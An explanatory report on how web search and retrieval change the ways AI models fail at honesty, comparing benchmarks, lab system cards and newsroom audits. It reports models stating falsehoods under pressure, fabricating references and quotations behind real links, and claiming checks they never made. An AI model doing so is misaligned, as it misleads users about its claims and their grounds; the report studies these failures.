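# How tool and search access changes the ways AI models fail to be honest

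## How answering with search differs from answering from memory

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Given only a question, it answers from memory, meaning what it picked up in training and can state without looking anything up. Papers call this parametric knowledge, because it is stored in the model's numerical parameters, and they call the setting closed-book. Training data ends at a date called the training cutoff, so the model's memory holds little or nothing about what came later. Most widely used assistants can now also search. In retrieval, software around the model finds documents for a question and puts their text into the model's context, which is the text in front of it when it answers. A search agent is a model that writes its own queries, chooses which pages to open and decides when to stop. A deep research system uses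 one or more search agents to produce a long report with citations.

Language models were answering questions with retrieved text before chat assistants made the practice familiar. In 2020, Patrick Lewis and colleagues at Facebook AI Research and two universities published the paper that named retrieval-augmented generation. In their method, a retriever picks Wikipedia passages that resemble the question, and a text generator uses those passages to write its answer. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) replaced the fixed retriever with a text-only browser, in which a version of GPT-3 typed queries, followed links and copied passages as references. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) was trained with human ratings to back its answers with verbatim quotations from pages. The hope was that a model with the right page in front of it would not need to invent facts, and that readers could check its references. Commercial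 "generative search engines" soon took the same approach. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), an early audit of these products, found many sentences that their citations did not fully support. The approach also assumed that retrieved text is more reliable than the model's own memory, an assumption that *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) states and disputes.

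### What honesty means for a model that can look things up

Here, an honest model makes only claims it has grounds for, and truthfully reports where they came from and what it did to check them.

Published definitions of honesty already address whether a model has grounds for its claims. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) collects a range of definitions, some of which include accuracy, and finds two elements in the most widely accepted ones: self-knowledge (recognising what one does and does not know) and self-expression (conveying that knowledge faithfully). Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, say that an honest speaker asserts what the evidence warrants, qualifies what is uncertain and withholds the rest. Honest reporting of where a claim came from matters much more once a model can search. A model answering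 from memory has little to report about a claim's origin, but a search agent has a log of queries, opened pages and tool results. Most users never look at this log, so they depend on the agent's own account of it.

Accuracy, meaning whether an answer is true, is separate from honesty. A lucky guess stated as established fact is accurate but dishonest, while a hedged answer drawn from a good page that happens to contain an error is honest but inaccurate. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the two separately in *The MASK Benchmark*. They gave each model a reason to misstate a fact, for example by asking it to draft a press statement, and then asked about the same fact several times in neutral terms to establish what it would answer without pressure. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and less honest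 (−0.60). The models are now old and came from developers with different training habits, so the negative correlation should not be given much weight. Still, honesty did not rise along with accuracy, which is enough to support the distinction.

Ren and colleagues studied lying, which they define as making a statement that differs from one's belief in order to get someone to accept it. That definition is too narrow for search, because a model that attaches the wrong page to a claim may hold no belief about the page at all, and intent is hard to establish from outside. It is easier to check whether the model had grounds for the claim, since the log and the pages can be inspected. This standard is demanding. A model that misreads a page and states the result flatly has asserted something without grounds, even though nothing in the process aimed to mislead anyone. One could fairly call that carelessness,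 but it still misinforms the reader.

### How closed-book answers go wrong

The simplest error is invention, also called confabulation, in which the model fills a gap in its knowledge with something that was never true. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that do not exist, cites earlier findings that fabrication is more likely the rarer a concept is in the training data. It also points to training that encourages models to answer when unsure. A test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise illustrates the incentive, because a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Some wrong answers do not come from a gap in knowledge. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the term "semantic illusion" for cases where a model gets a question wrong but answers an equivalent version correctly.

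Stale recall is different again. Here the answer was once true. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) traces it to parameters that stay fixed after training while the facts move on. Most work lumps stale recall together with invention, and the best evidence for keeping them apart comes from Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*. They built 3,511 questions about heads of government, head coaches, chairs and owners, using a database that dates each person's tenure to the day, and put them to six small open models with cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. A wrong answer that matched some earlier holder of the post was a memory out of date. One that matched nobody in the record was an invention. Llama 2, with a 2022 cutoff, named Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, by which time Shapiro held the office. For the 2026 coach of the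 football club NK Lokomotiva it gave Bilić, who appears nowhere in the club's recorded timeline. (Elbadry and colleagues also separate the holder at the cutoff from still older ones. Both count as stale recall here, since both answers were once true.)

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words, so low entropy means high confidence. In the same study, it averaged 1.12 for correct answers about facts that had not changed, 1.99 for stale recall and 2.93 for inventions. Stale answers therefore look more confident than invented ones on average, but the ranges overlap heavily. A filter that flagged the most uncertain answers still missed 55% of stale recalls, and 31% of stale recalls were more confident than the median correct answer. A simple classifier reading the models' internal activations separated stale recall from invention more clearly, scoring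 0.89 to 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

These models have two to nine billion parameters, and the numbers may not carry over to the largest systems. The distinction still matters for search because the remedies differ. A single current page can correct a stale answer. If the model has invented a person or a law, there is no page to find, and at best the search returns nothing and prompts the model to abstain, meaning it declines to answer or says that the evidence does not settle the question.

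Models can make any of these errors with unwarranted confidence. In August 2026, Şenol and colleagues measured this with 3,000 questions near the edge of what a model could know: made-up entities, events after the cutoff, very obscure facts, and short documents with the answer blanked out. Search, tools and extended reasoning were off. On most of these questions, the honest response is to hedge or abstain. The share of unqualified falsehoods ranged from 11% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 65% for GPT-4o mini. Newer models were not reliably better. Claude 3 Haiku, one of the oldest tested, also had a rate of 11%, while GPT-5.4-mini had a rate of 63%. When the models did commit to an answer, the average gap between their stated confidence and their actual accuracy was 14 percentage points for Claude 5 Sonnet and 74 for Gemma 4 31B. The automatic scoring somewhat exaggerated the differences between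 models compared with human coders. Nearly all the models found the answer once the experimenters restored the blanked-out text, so weak reading skill does not explain the results.

A model answering from memory can also invent references. It generates a title, an author and a year the same way it generates the sentence they are meant to support, and nothing ties the result to a real document. Şenol and colleagues give the example of a legal answer that cites a statute no legislature ever passed. They reasonably treat this as worse than an ordinary mistake, because the citation makes the claim seem more authoritative than it is.

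### The steps of an answer with search

A search-equipped answer passes through a series of steps, and each can fail in its own way.

| Step | What can go wrong | Closed-book counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to search | The model answers from memory although the fact has changed or was never in memory | Stale recall, invention |
| Write the query | The query drops a place, date or condition that matters | Misunderstanding the question |
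| Choose pages | The model opens a dated, weak or irrelevant page and leaves the good one unopened | None when answering; developers chose the sources when they assembled the training data |
| Read | The model takes the wrong figure or misses an exception | None |
| Reconcile with memory | The model keeps a stale memory against a good page, or gives up a correct memory for a bad page | Contradictory training data, with no page to compare |
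| Write | The answer goes further than the pages, or loses their conditions | Unwarranted confidence |
| Cite and report | A real page does not support the claim, or the model describes a check it never made | Invented reference |

How much control the model has over these steps makes a large difference to its accuracy. In *CIVI*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked ten models 4,097 multiple-choice questions about public services in Canada, the United States and Australia. A single fixed retrieval raised average accuracy by less than one percentage point over answering from memory. Letting the models run up to three rounds of their own searches raised it by 10 points.

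A traveller might ask whether a 200 ml bottle of sun cream can go through security at Heathrow in hand luggage. It can. According to Heathrow's *Hand baggage and liquids*, containers of up to 2 litres may stay in the bag at all of its terminals, except on flights to Australia, where the limit is 100 ml. For most of the past two decades the answer was no, because the limit was 100 ml. In *Airport security rules*, the travel correspondent Simon Calder traces that limit to a bomb plot that police uncovered in 2006, and reports that Heathrow announced the completion of its new scanners on 23 January 2026.

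The training data of a model with a 2025 cutoff therefore contains the old rule many times and the new one never, and nothing in the question hints at a change. The model must first decide to search. Many systems search when the model seems unsure, but the results of Elbadry and colleagues suggest that this may not trigger a search here, because a model can give an outdated answer with full confidence. Search rates also vary widely between models. In CIVI, Gemini 3 Flash searched on 13.5% of questions and DeepSeek V3.2 on nearly all of them. Most of the models that sometimes skipped the search did so on questions they found easier, but Gemini 3 Flash did slightly worse on the questions it left unsearched than it did closed-book across the whole test.

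The model then has to write a query, and it can leave out the detail that determines the answer, as "Sun cream hand luggage UK" leaves out the airport. *Look It Up* (2025) examined cases where models searched but still answered wrongly, and attributed roughly half of the failures on its static questions to poor queries. On its dynamic questions, outdated or weak sources caused about as many failures as poor queries, or more.

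A decent query might return Heathrow's page, Calder's article, some news from the summer of 2024 and the government's general guidance, *Hand luggage restrictions at UK airports*. The government page looks the most official, but it says only that the limit is 100 ml at most airports and that some may allow 2 litres, without naming Heathrow. A model that opens only this page is relying on a respectable source that cannot answer the question. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) documents a real example of this kind of failure. The search results contained three of the four pages with the needed evidence, but the agent twice opened parts of a list of the world's largest mosques instead and named the wrong mosque.

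Suppose the model does open Heathrow's page. The model remembers a limit of 100 ml, but the page correctly gives 2 litres. This is a knowledge conflict, a case where context and memory give different answers. A careless reading can still go wrong, because the page also mentions 100 ml, once for Australia and again in a warning about other airports. If the model had instead opened a news story from June 2024, when the government ordered airports with new scanners to go back to the old limit, the page and memory would have agreed but both would have been out of date, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it looks.

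Even when the model reads a source correctly, it can overgeneralize from it in the answer. "UK airports now allow 2 litres" is false at Manchester, where Calder reports that liquids may stay in the bag but the 100 ml limit still applies. The traveller also needs to know about the return flight, since Frankfurt, Madrid and Paris Charles de Gaulle all keep the old limit. The citation should point to Heathrow's page. If the model says it "checked Heathrow's website" when it saw only a line of preview text in the search results, it gives a false account of how it reached its advice, even if the advice is good.

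To find out which steps fail most often, Liu and colleagues reran every question their agents had got wrong, with search off and the correct government page in the context. If the model still failed, they attributed the failure to comprehension. If it succeeded, they checked the log of the original run to see whether the model had skipped the search, searched without finding the page, or found the page and still answered wrongly. On average, 34.5% of failures came from skipping the search and 37.6% from not finding the page. Comprehension accounted for less than 5% in every model. In the remaining failures, about a quarter of the total, the model had found the right page but answered wrongly, even though it answered correctly when given the page directly.

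So on this test, most failures happen before the model starts reading. The test's design makes this result more likely, because each answer was on a single page, typically of about a thousand words, and the multiple-choice format left little room for errors in writing the answer. The "not found" group also includes runs where the model misread another adequate page, because the log check looked for only one particular address.

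### Accuracy, faithfulness and the two citation measures

Accuracy measures how well an answer matches the world, and faithfulness measures how well it matches its sources, whether or not they are right. Two other measures assess the citations, and this report uses Liu, Zhang and Liang's definitions of them. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a source that are fully supported by the sources they cite. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. A claim counts as supported if a reader would accept the sentence "according to the cited pages, ..." followed by the claim. Every statement about the outside world counts as needing a source, including obvious ones such as that the Pope is Catholic.

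Suppose a longer answer about flying with liquids makes 10 such claims and has 12 citations. If the citations fully support 6 of the claims, recall is 6/10, or 60%. If 9 of the citations support their claim, precision is 9/12, or 75%. The figures differ because a claim can have several citations or none. For example, three of the supported claims could have two supporting citations each and the other three could have one each, for a total of nine. The three citations that don't support their claim could be on two other claims, leaving two claims with no citation.

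Either number is easy to raise at the expense of the other. Citing every page on the web for every claim would give high recall but very low precision. Citing one safe claim and leaving the other nine uncited gives a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. Researchers therefore often report the harmonic mean of the two, called F1, which is about 67% in the earlier example.

Citation scoring needs a separate rule for sources that support only part of a claim. In the claim "Heathrow allows 2 litres except on flights to Australia, while Frankfurt keeps the 100 ml limit", Heathrow's page supports the exception and Calder's article supports the part about Frankfurt. Together they support the whole sentence, so both citations count as good. These rules don't handle abstention well, because a declined question has no citations to score. One of the four search engines in the 2023 audit gave no answer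 to almost 23% of queries, while the others answered nearly everything.

None of these measures can replace another. In May 2024 a search engine told its users to put glue in pizza sauce. Pham and Tran point out that the advice was faithful to a page the system had retrieved, a joke in a forum thread. The advice was false, but a citation to the thread would have counted as correct under both citation measures. Giving the advice was still a failure of honesty, because a forum joke doesn't justify unqualified cooking advice. Now suppose an assistant tells the traveller that Heathrow allows 2-litre containers and cites the government's general page. The claim is true, but the citation would fail, because a reader who follows the link will find only that some airports may allow this, with no mention of Heathrow.

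## The case that search makes assistants more truthful

The labs that build AI assistants are the main defenders of the view that search removes more errors than it adds. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, says that ChatGPT browses by default and that the company trained the models to browse well for up-to-date information.

The argument is that search can often supply the rare or recent facts that a model's memory lacks, and that models seldom misread the right page once they have it, as tests by Şenol and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues suggest. Search brings new errors, but on this view they are fewer than the errors models make without search, and better search engines should reduce them further.

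### OpenAI's figures for GPT-5

Two sets of error rates in the system card seem, at first glance, to prove that search makes assistants more truthful. The first comes from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking, the slower reasoning model, got 40% of them wrong, and gpt-5-main, the fast model that handled most questions in ChatGPT, got 47% wrong. OpenAI also graded answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing on. In the card's chart of those results, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims and 9.6% of gpt-5-main's were wrong.

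Comparing 40% with 4.5% reveals almost nothing about search, because both the questions and the units differ. SimpleQA grades each answer as right, wrong or abstained, so the three rates add up to 100%. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports results for two smaller models: gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% of questions and abstained on 52%, while the older o4-mini was wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. The ChatGPT figure counts claims within longer answers to everyday requests, and many of those claims are presumably easy. The average gpt-5-thinking response had 7.2 correct claims, so a 4.5% error rate means roughly one wrong claim in every three responses.

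In the same chart, OpenAI's older reasoning model o3 also had browsing on, and 12.7% of its claims were wrong. At least one major error appeared in 22% of its responses, compared with 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking. Most of GPT-5's advantage over o3 in this test must therefore come from something other than web access. The figures are rough, because a judge model with web access did the grading and humans who checked its verdicts agreed with 75% of them. OpenAI looked at the disagreements and thought the judge model tended to catch more real errors than the humans did.

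These rates also can't be tracked through to the newest models. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%, New Data Shows* reports from the GPT-5.2 card that 0.8% of that model's claims were wrong. The same card put gpt-5-thinking at 1.1%, about a quarter of its August 2025 rate, while its share of responses with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%, so the prompts or the grading must have changed. The next cards report a different test, using conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but responses contained an error only 3% less often, because the new model made more claims per response. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on such conversations and warns against treating the rates as representative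 of ordinary use. These results suggest steady improvement in the models, but they don't isolate the effect of search.

### The same questions with and without search

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report in *HalluHard* that gpt-5-thinking reached 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA with web search, compared with the 55% that OpenAI measured without it. About 3% of the test's reference answers are thought to be wrong, so there is little room for a higher score. Because SimpleQA uses only questions whose answers should not change over time, the gain comes from filling gaps in the model's memory and owes little to correcting outdated facts. Accuracy without search was not improving between versions either, since OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the October 2025 version of the model got 52% of SimpleQA wrong, compared with 49% for the August version.

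Search engines suit short questions with one undisputed answer, so long answers are a harder test. OpenAI ran three sets of prompts with browsing off and on. Two sets, from LongFact, call for detailed answers about concepts and about specific objects, such as people and places. The third, FActScore, calls for biographies of notable people. The judge model, o3, listed every factual claim in each response and looked each one up. The table gives the percentage of claims o3 marked false, from the charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

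| Prompts | gpt-5-thinking, off → on | o3, off → on | o4-mini, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1 → 0.7 | 5.9 → 4.5 | 2.3 → 3.1 |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4 → 0.8 | 7.9 → 5.1 | 9.6 → 4.1 |
| FActScore, biographies | 3.7 → 1.0 | 24.2 → 5.7 | 37.7 → 5.1 |

Browsing helped most on biographies, where the models were least accurate from memory. On broad concepts, the models made few errors without browsing, and o4-mini did slightly worse with it. The results probably overstate the benefit of browsing, because the judge checked claims on the same web that the models had searched. If a model copied an error from a popular page, the judge could find the same page and accept the error.

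HalluHard itself is much stricter. Fan and colleagues assembled 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model played the user, asking two follow-up questions, and the tested model had to cite sources for its factual claims. In the first three fields, a judge model took up to five claims from each response, opened the cited sources (including PDFs), and failed any claim that had a wrong reference or was not in its source. In programming, where citations are rare, the judge failed a whole response for any invented package, import or function. On a sample of about 120 claims from the research questions, the judge agreed with two human annotators on 97% of verdicts about references and 88% of verdicts about content.

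These are the failure rates, in percent, for the two models that Fan and colleagues ran both ways.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5, without → with search | GPT-5.2-thinking, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 → 33.0 | 33.5 → 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 → 29.6 | 75.3 → 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 → 29.2 | 74.0 → 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 → 29.0 | 32.2 → 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 → 30.2 | 53.8 → 38.2 |

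Search halved the average failure rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by over a quarter for GPT-5.2-thinking, though each model got slightly worse in one field. The biggest change was in invented or garbled references. On research questions, these fell from 38.6% of claims to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. This is consistent with a *Nature* report, reposted by Human Progress as *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less Than Previous Models Do*, in which a researcher says GPT-5 got 39% of citations wrong without internet access. Claims that went beyond their source fell by a smaller proportion. GPT-5.2-thinking still made them 51.6% of the time with search, down from 73.8%. Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the links they retrieved.

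HalluHard measures whether a claim's cited source supports it, not whether the claim is true. A model fails if it remembers a medical fact correctly but cites the wrong guideline, and models that have to cite from memory often make this mistake. The drop from 60% to 30% therefore probably overstates how many false beliefs search would spare a reader. The drop is a better measure of honesty, since a made-up reference leaves the reader with no visible basis for the claim.

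Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller test that helps explain why search works. They asked models short questions about fictitious artworks and research papers, and about real ones that few people know. Models abstained more readily on the fictitious items and made more errors on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that an obscure paper leaves just enough trace in the training data to encourage a guess; a search engine can find the paper itself.

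### News from the same day

Search should matter most for events after the training cutoff. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this daily from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day they collected that day's stories from six BBC services (in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish). They had Gemini 3 Flash turn the stories into 2,100 five-option questions about specific details, then asked six models every question with search on. Gemini 3 Flash scored 95.6%, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%.

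They then reran the questions from the US and Canada service with search off. Accuracy dropped from 89–97% to 51–61%, where guessing would give 20%. Grok 4's errors rose from about one a day to twelve, out of 25 questions. This is the largest effect on current facts in these tests when the same questions are compared with and without search. It is also the most predictable, since no model could have read the stories in training. A model without search could honestly have said that it hadn't read them, but none of the five answer options allowed for that.

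Multiple choice raises the scores too. On a single day in April, Suzgun and colleagues tested models on 850 paired items, and average accuracy was 87% with multiple choice but about 70% when the models had to write their own answers. The ranking of the models was the same in both formats.

The benefits were uneven across languages. Every model was least accurate in Hindi, averaging 79% compared with 89–91% elsewhere. The models wrote Hindi fluently, but their searches often led to English pages with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article gave Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, while English sources gave 10–12%, and models used the English figures. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi outlet. Some of the gap comes from BBC Hindi's larger share of local stories, which are harder in any language. The researchers also sent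 all queries from servers in the United States, which may have pushed the results towards English.

Suzgun and colleagues had three judge models sort all 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8% of cases the search had found nothing adequate, and in another 32.7% it had found a page on the right topic with different details. Misreading the correct source accounted for only 3.3%. All three judges agreed on just over half of the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the 71.5% total for retrieval is very close to the share of failures that Liu and colleagues attributed to skipped or unsuccessful searches. This is encouraging for defenders of search because it traces most of the remaining errors to indexing, ranking and query writing, which engineers can improve without changing how the model reads. But to a user, an answer drawn faithfully from a page with the wrong details looks the same as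 a correct one.

Models did far worse on questions with false premises. Over four days, Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in questions from the English set and added an answer option for insufficient information. One BBC story credited the Center for Progressive Reform with finding that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question attributed the finding to the Heritage Foundation and asked for the percentage. Four models that had scored between 88% and 96% on normal questions scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time, and even Gemini 3 Pro, which was best at noticing the error, accepted it 20% of the time.

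The format makes this look somewhat worse than it is, because no option gave the reply a helpful person would give, that the figure is 53% but comes from a different group. Noticing a false premise also didn't always lead to the right answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78% of the false premises but chose the right option only 46% of the time. Search was on for both the normal and the altered questions, so we can't tell from the fall in accuracy whether search made the models more or less gullible. The fall does show that a score of 95% depends heavily on the user having the facts right.

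### Propaganda, compared with ordinary search

It is fair to compare chatbots that can search with search engines as well as with closed-book models, because most people who don't ask a chatbot will type the question into a search engine. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) makes this comparison. NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, on 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each story. In mid-July they put all 30 questions to six chatbots with internet access and to four search engines, three of which regularly showed AI summaries above the links.

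About three-quarters of the time, the chatbots clearly debunked the false story. One leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot rejected the premise. To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures to challenge the story. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. The chatbots failed less often, even though this standard was generous to search engines.

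AI summaries failed more often than plain links. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of those they answered, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Microsoft replied that its AI answers were grounded in search results, which is no doubt true, but the chatbots also had web access, so grounding alone can't explain the difference. A separate study cited by NPR found that about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews were not supported by the pages cited.

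Chatbots that reject a false story about a monastery can still accept a wrong name in a question about yesterday's news. One likely reason is that a search can find published debunkings of most well-known propaganda, but no correction exists for a detail that a researcher altered that morning. NPR quotes Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, whose working paper found that AI tools give more inaccurate information when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. When a correction does exist, chatbots can be good at finding it. Mike Caulfield, a specialist in digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR that the only debunking of one conspiracy theory was in Turkish, and that a chatbot found it and summarised it for him.

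The test is small, with only 30 questions, all in English. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many "failed" answers still gave useful context. NPR's example of a muddled answer makes that defence look weak. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying illegally in France, Meta AI presented a faked report as the work of the magazine *Le Point* and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

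The same-question tests support the laboratories' view on factual accuracy. When the question is sound and a good page exists, a model makes fewer errors with search than without it, and often far fewer. The tests are weaker evidence about honesty, because most of them reward correct answers and give no credit for admitting ignorance. To settle the matter, a laboratory or an outside group would have to run current models on the same open-ended questions with search on and off, let them abstain, and include questions that have false premises or that no page answers. If search also reduced confident falsehoods on those last two kinds of question, it would answer most of the sceptics' remaining objections about accuracy.

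## The case that search makes errors harder to see

Journalists, broadcasters, fact-checkers and some researchers who study retrieval make most of the case against search. They can accept that search lowers the overall error rate, because they worry about the errors that remain. A user who reads in a model's reply that its training data stops before an event knows the question is still open, but a wrong answer with three links under it gives no such warning.

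The first claim is that models abstain less when they have retrieved text, so they now give wrong answers to some questions they used to answer with "I don't know." The second is that a wrong or unsupported answer seems more authoritative because it names publishers. If both are true, an assistant can become both more accurate and harder to check.

### What happens to "I don't know"

The most careful study of the first point is *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which comes mostly from Google. It calls a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible, definite answer to the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory housed the Room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage naming CERN is sufficient, but a passage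 explaining what causes 404 errors is not, even though it is on topic. Because the answer doesn't have to be true, a model can judge whether a context is sufficient without knowing the right answer, but a page with a false answer can also count as sufficient.

Human annotators labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by whether the context was sufficient to answer the question, and Gemini 1.5 Pro matched their labels 93% of the time. Joren and colleagues then used the model to label the questions in three test sets. In FreshQA, which comes with web pages that people picked to support the answers, 23% of questions still lacked sufficient context. In Musique, whose questions require combining several facts, 55% did.

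Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without context and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's barely changed (34.4% to 31.2%). Retrieval is supposed to reduce abstention, so these drops are a problem only if the new answers were wrong. The paper doesn't specify which questions the percentages cover. Claude's 52% can't be a share of all of FreshQA, because the paper's other results imply that Claude got about 64% of that set right. Both the 52% and Gemini's 18.6% do fit the roughly 102 FreshQA questions with insufficient context. If that reading is correct, Gemini declined all of these questions without context, then got 41% right and 40% wrong when given insufficient context.

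Rashtchian and Juan report a larger change for Gemma, a smaller open model, which gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. But the first figure covers a whole question set, while the second covers only the questions with insufficient context, which are probably harder. The error rate of another small model, Mistral 7B, fell when it was given context, from 63.6% to 59.4% on Musique and from 60.4% to 44.2% on HotPotQA, a question set based on Wikipedia. Without context, Mistral had abstained on only 30% of the Musique questions and 8% of the HotPotQA questions, so its abstention rate had less room to fall than Claude's or Gemini's.

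The hand-labelled pairs are simpler to interpret, though only about 52 of them had insufficient context. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered wrongly 3.2% of the time when the context was sufficient and 36.5% when it wasn't. The five models abstained on 50% to 73% of the questions with insufficient context, but still gave wrong answers to between 15% and 40% of those questions.

Joren and colleagues restored some of the lost caution with a separate filter. It combined the sufficiency label with the model's stated confidence and blocked the weakest answers. Accuracy on the remaining answers rose by 2–10%. Training Mistral on examples that ended in "I don't know" did not make it abstain more often.

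NewsGuard found a similar shift in commercial chatbots. Its audits question the leading chatbots about false stories in the news and count how many replies repeat the story, debunk it or give no answer. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten chatbots repeated the falsehood in 18% of replies in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025, while non-answers fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard blames real-time search, which let the chatbots answer every question but exposed them to unreliable sites, some set up by propagandists.

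These figures imply that debunkings also rose, from 51% to 65%. Non-answers fell by 31 percentage points; falsehoods gained about 17 of those points and debunkings 14. Replies that gave an answer also became less reliable, as the share that were false rose from 26% to 35%.

The near doubling depends heavily on which months are compared. NewsGuard (2025) measured 28.5% false replies in June 2025, while NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives 20%, barely above the August 2024 figure. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports more than 28% for January 2026. The January audit used only ten false stories, and the June audit put just 30 prompts to each chatbot, so a few unusually convincing stories can change the rate substantially. The fall in non-answers looks steadier, from 11.5% in June 2025 to 5% in July and none in August.

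Search also can't explain every change. Euronews (2025) notes that Perplexity went from giving no false replies in August 2024 to nearly half of its replies being false a year later, and that NewsGuard offered no explanation. Perplexity had been built around web search from the start, so it can't have got worse by gaining web access. The audits never ran the same chatbots with search switched off, so they can't separate the effect of search from the effects of other changes.

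### Wrong answers with a publisher's name on them

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism of whether eight search tools could identify the source of a news article. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from every article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. They were bad at declining to answer when they couldn't find the article, and the paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than the free ones. Some tools made up links or cited copies of the article on other sites. A publisher's licensing deal with an AI company did not guarantee that the company's product would cite the publisher correctly.

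Few people ask a chatbot to trace an excerpt, so the 60% error rate doesn't represent everyday use. The task was not hard for a search engine, because the researchers had picked excerpts that brought up the original among Google's first three results. Some of the publishers had told the tools' crawlers not to access their sites. A tool that complied could have honestly answered that it had no access.

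The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC asked more ordinary questions. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions that audiences had asked, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They graded 2,709 responses and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, in 31% of responses, followed by accuracy problems, in 20%. Across all the questions, including some that individual broadcasters added, the assistants refused to answer only 17 times out of 3,113.

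Gemini accounts for much of the 31%. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its responses, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average is about 18%. The prompts may have contributed, because each began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The EBU suspects that Gemini followed this instruction only superficially, writing "according to CBC News" above a list of links that contained nothing from CBC. Evaluators saw vague or false attributions of this kind in 54% of Gemini's responses and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's.

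Other examples don't depend on the prompt in the same way. When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity produced quotations from the city council and a trade union that the journalists could not find anywhere, and attached links to real BBC articles. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, called references like these "ceremonial citations". They are harder to catch than invented links, which lead to an error page, because a reader has to read the whole article to discover that the quotation isn't there. HalluHard found that search greatly reduces invented references but has less effect on claims that go beyond their source, so the remaining errors are more often ones that take longer to check.

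The broadcasters have reasons to grade strictly, since they say AI answers divert audiences from trusted news and they want regulators to act. Their own staff also marked the responses. No second international round seems to have followed. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* says the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 results. Over the same period, the share of people who use chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in the Reuters Institute's annual surveys.

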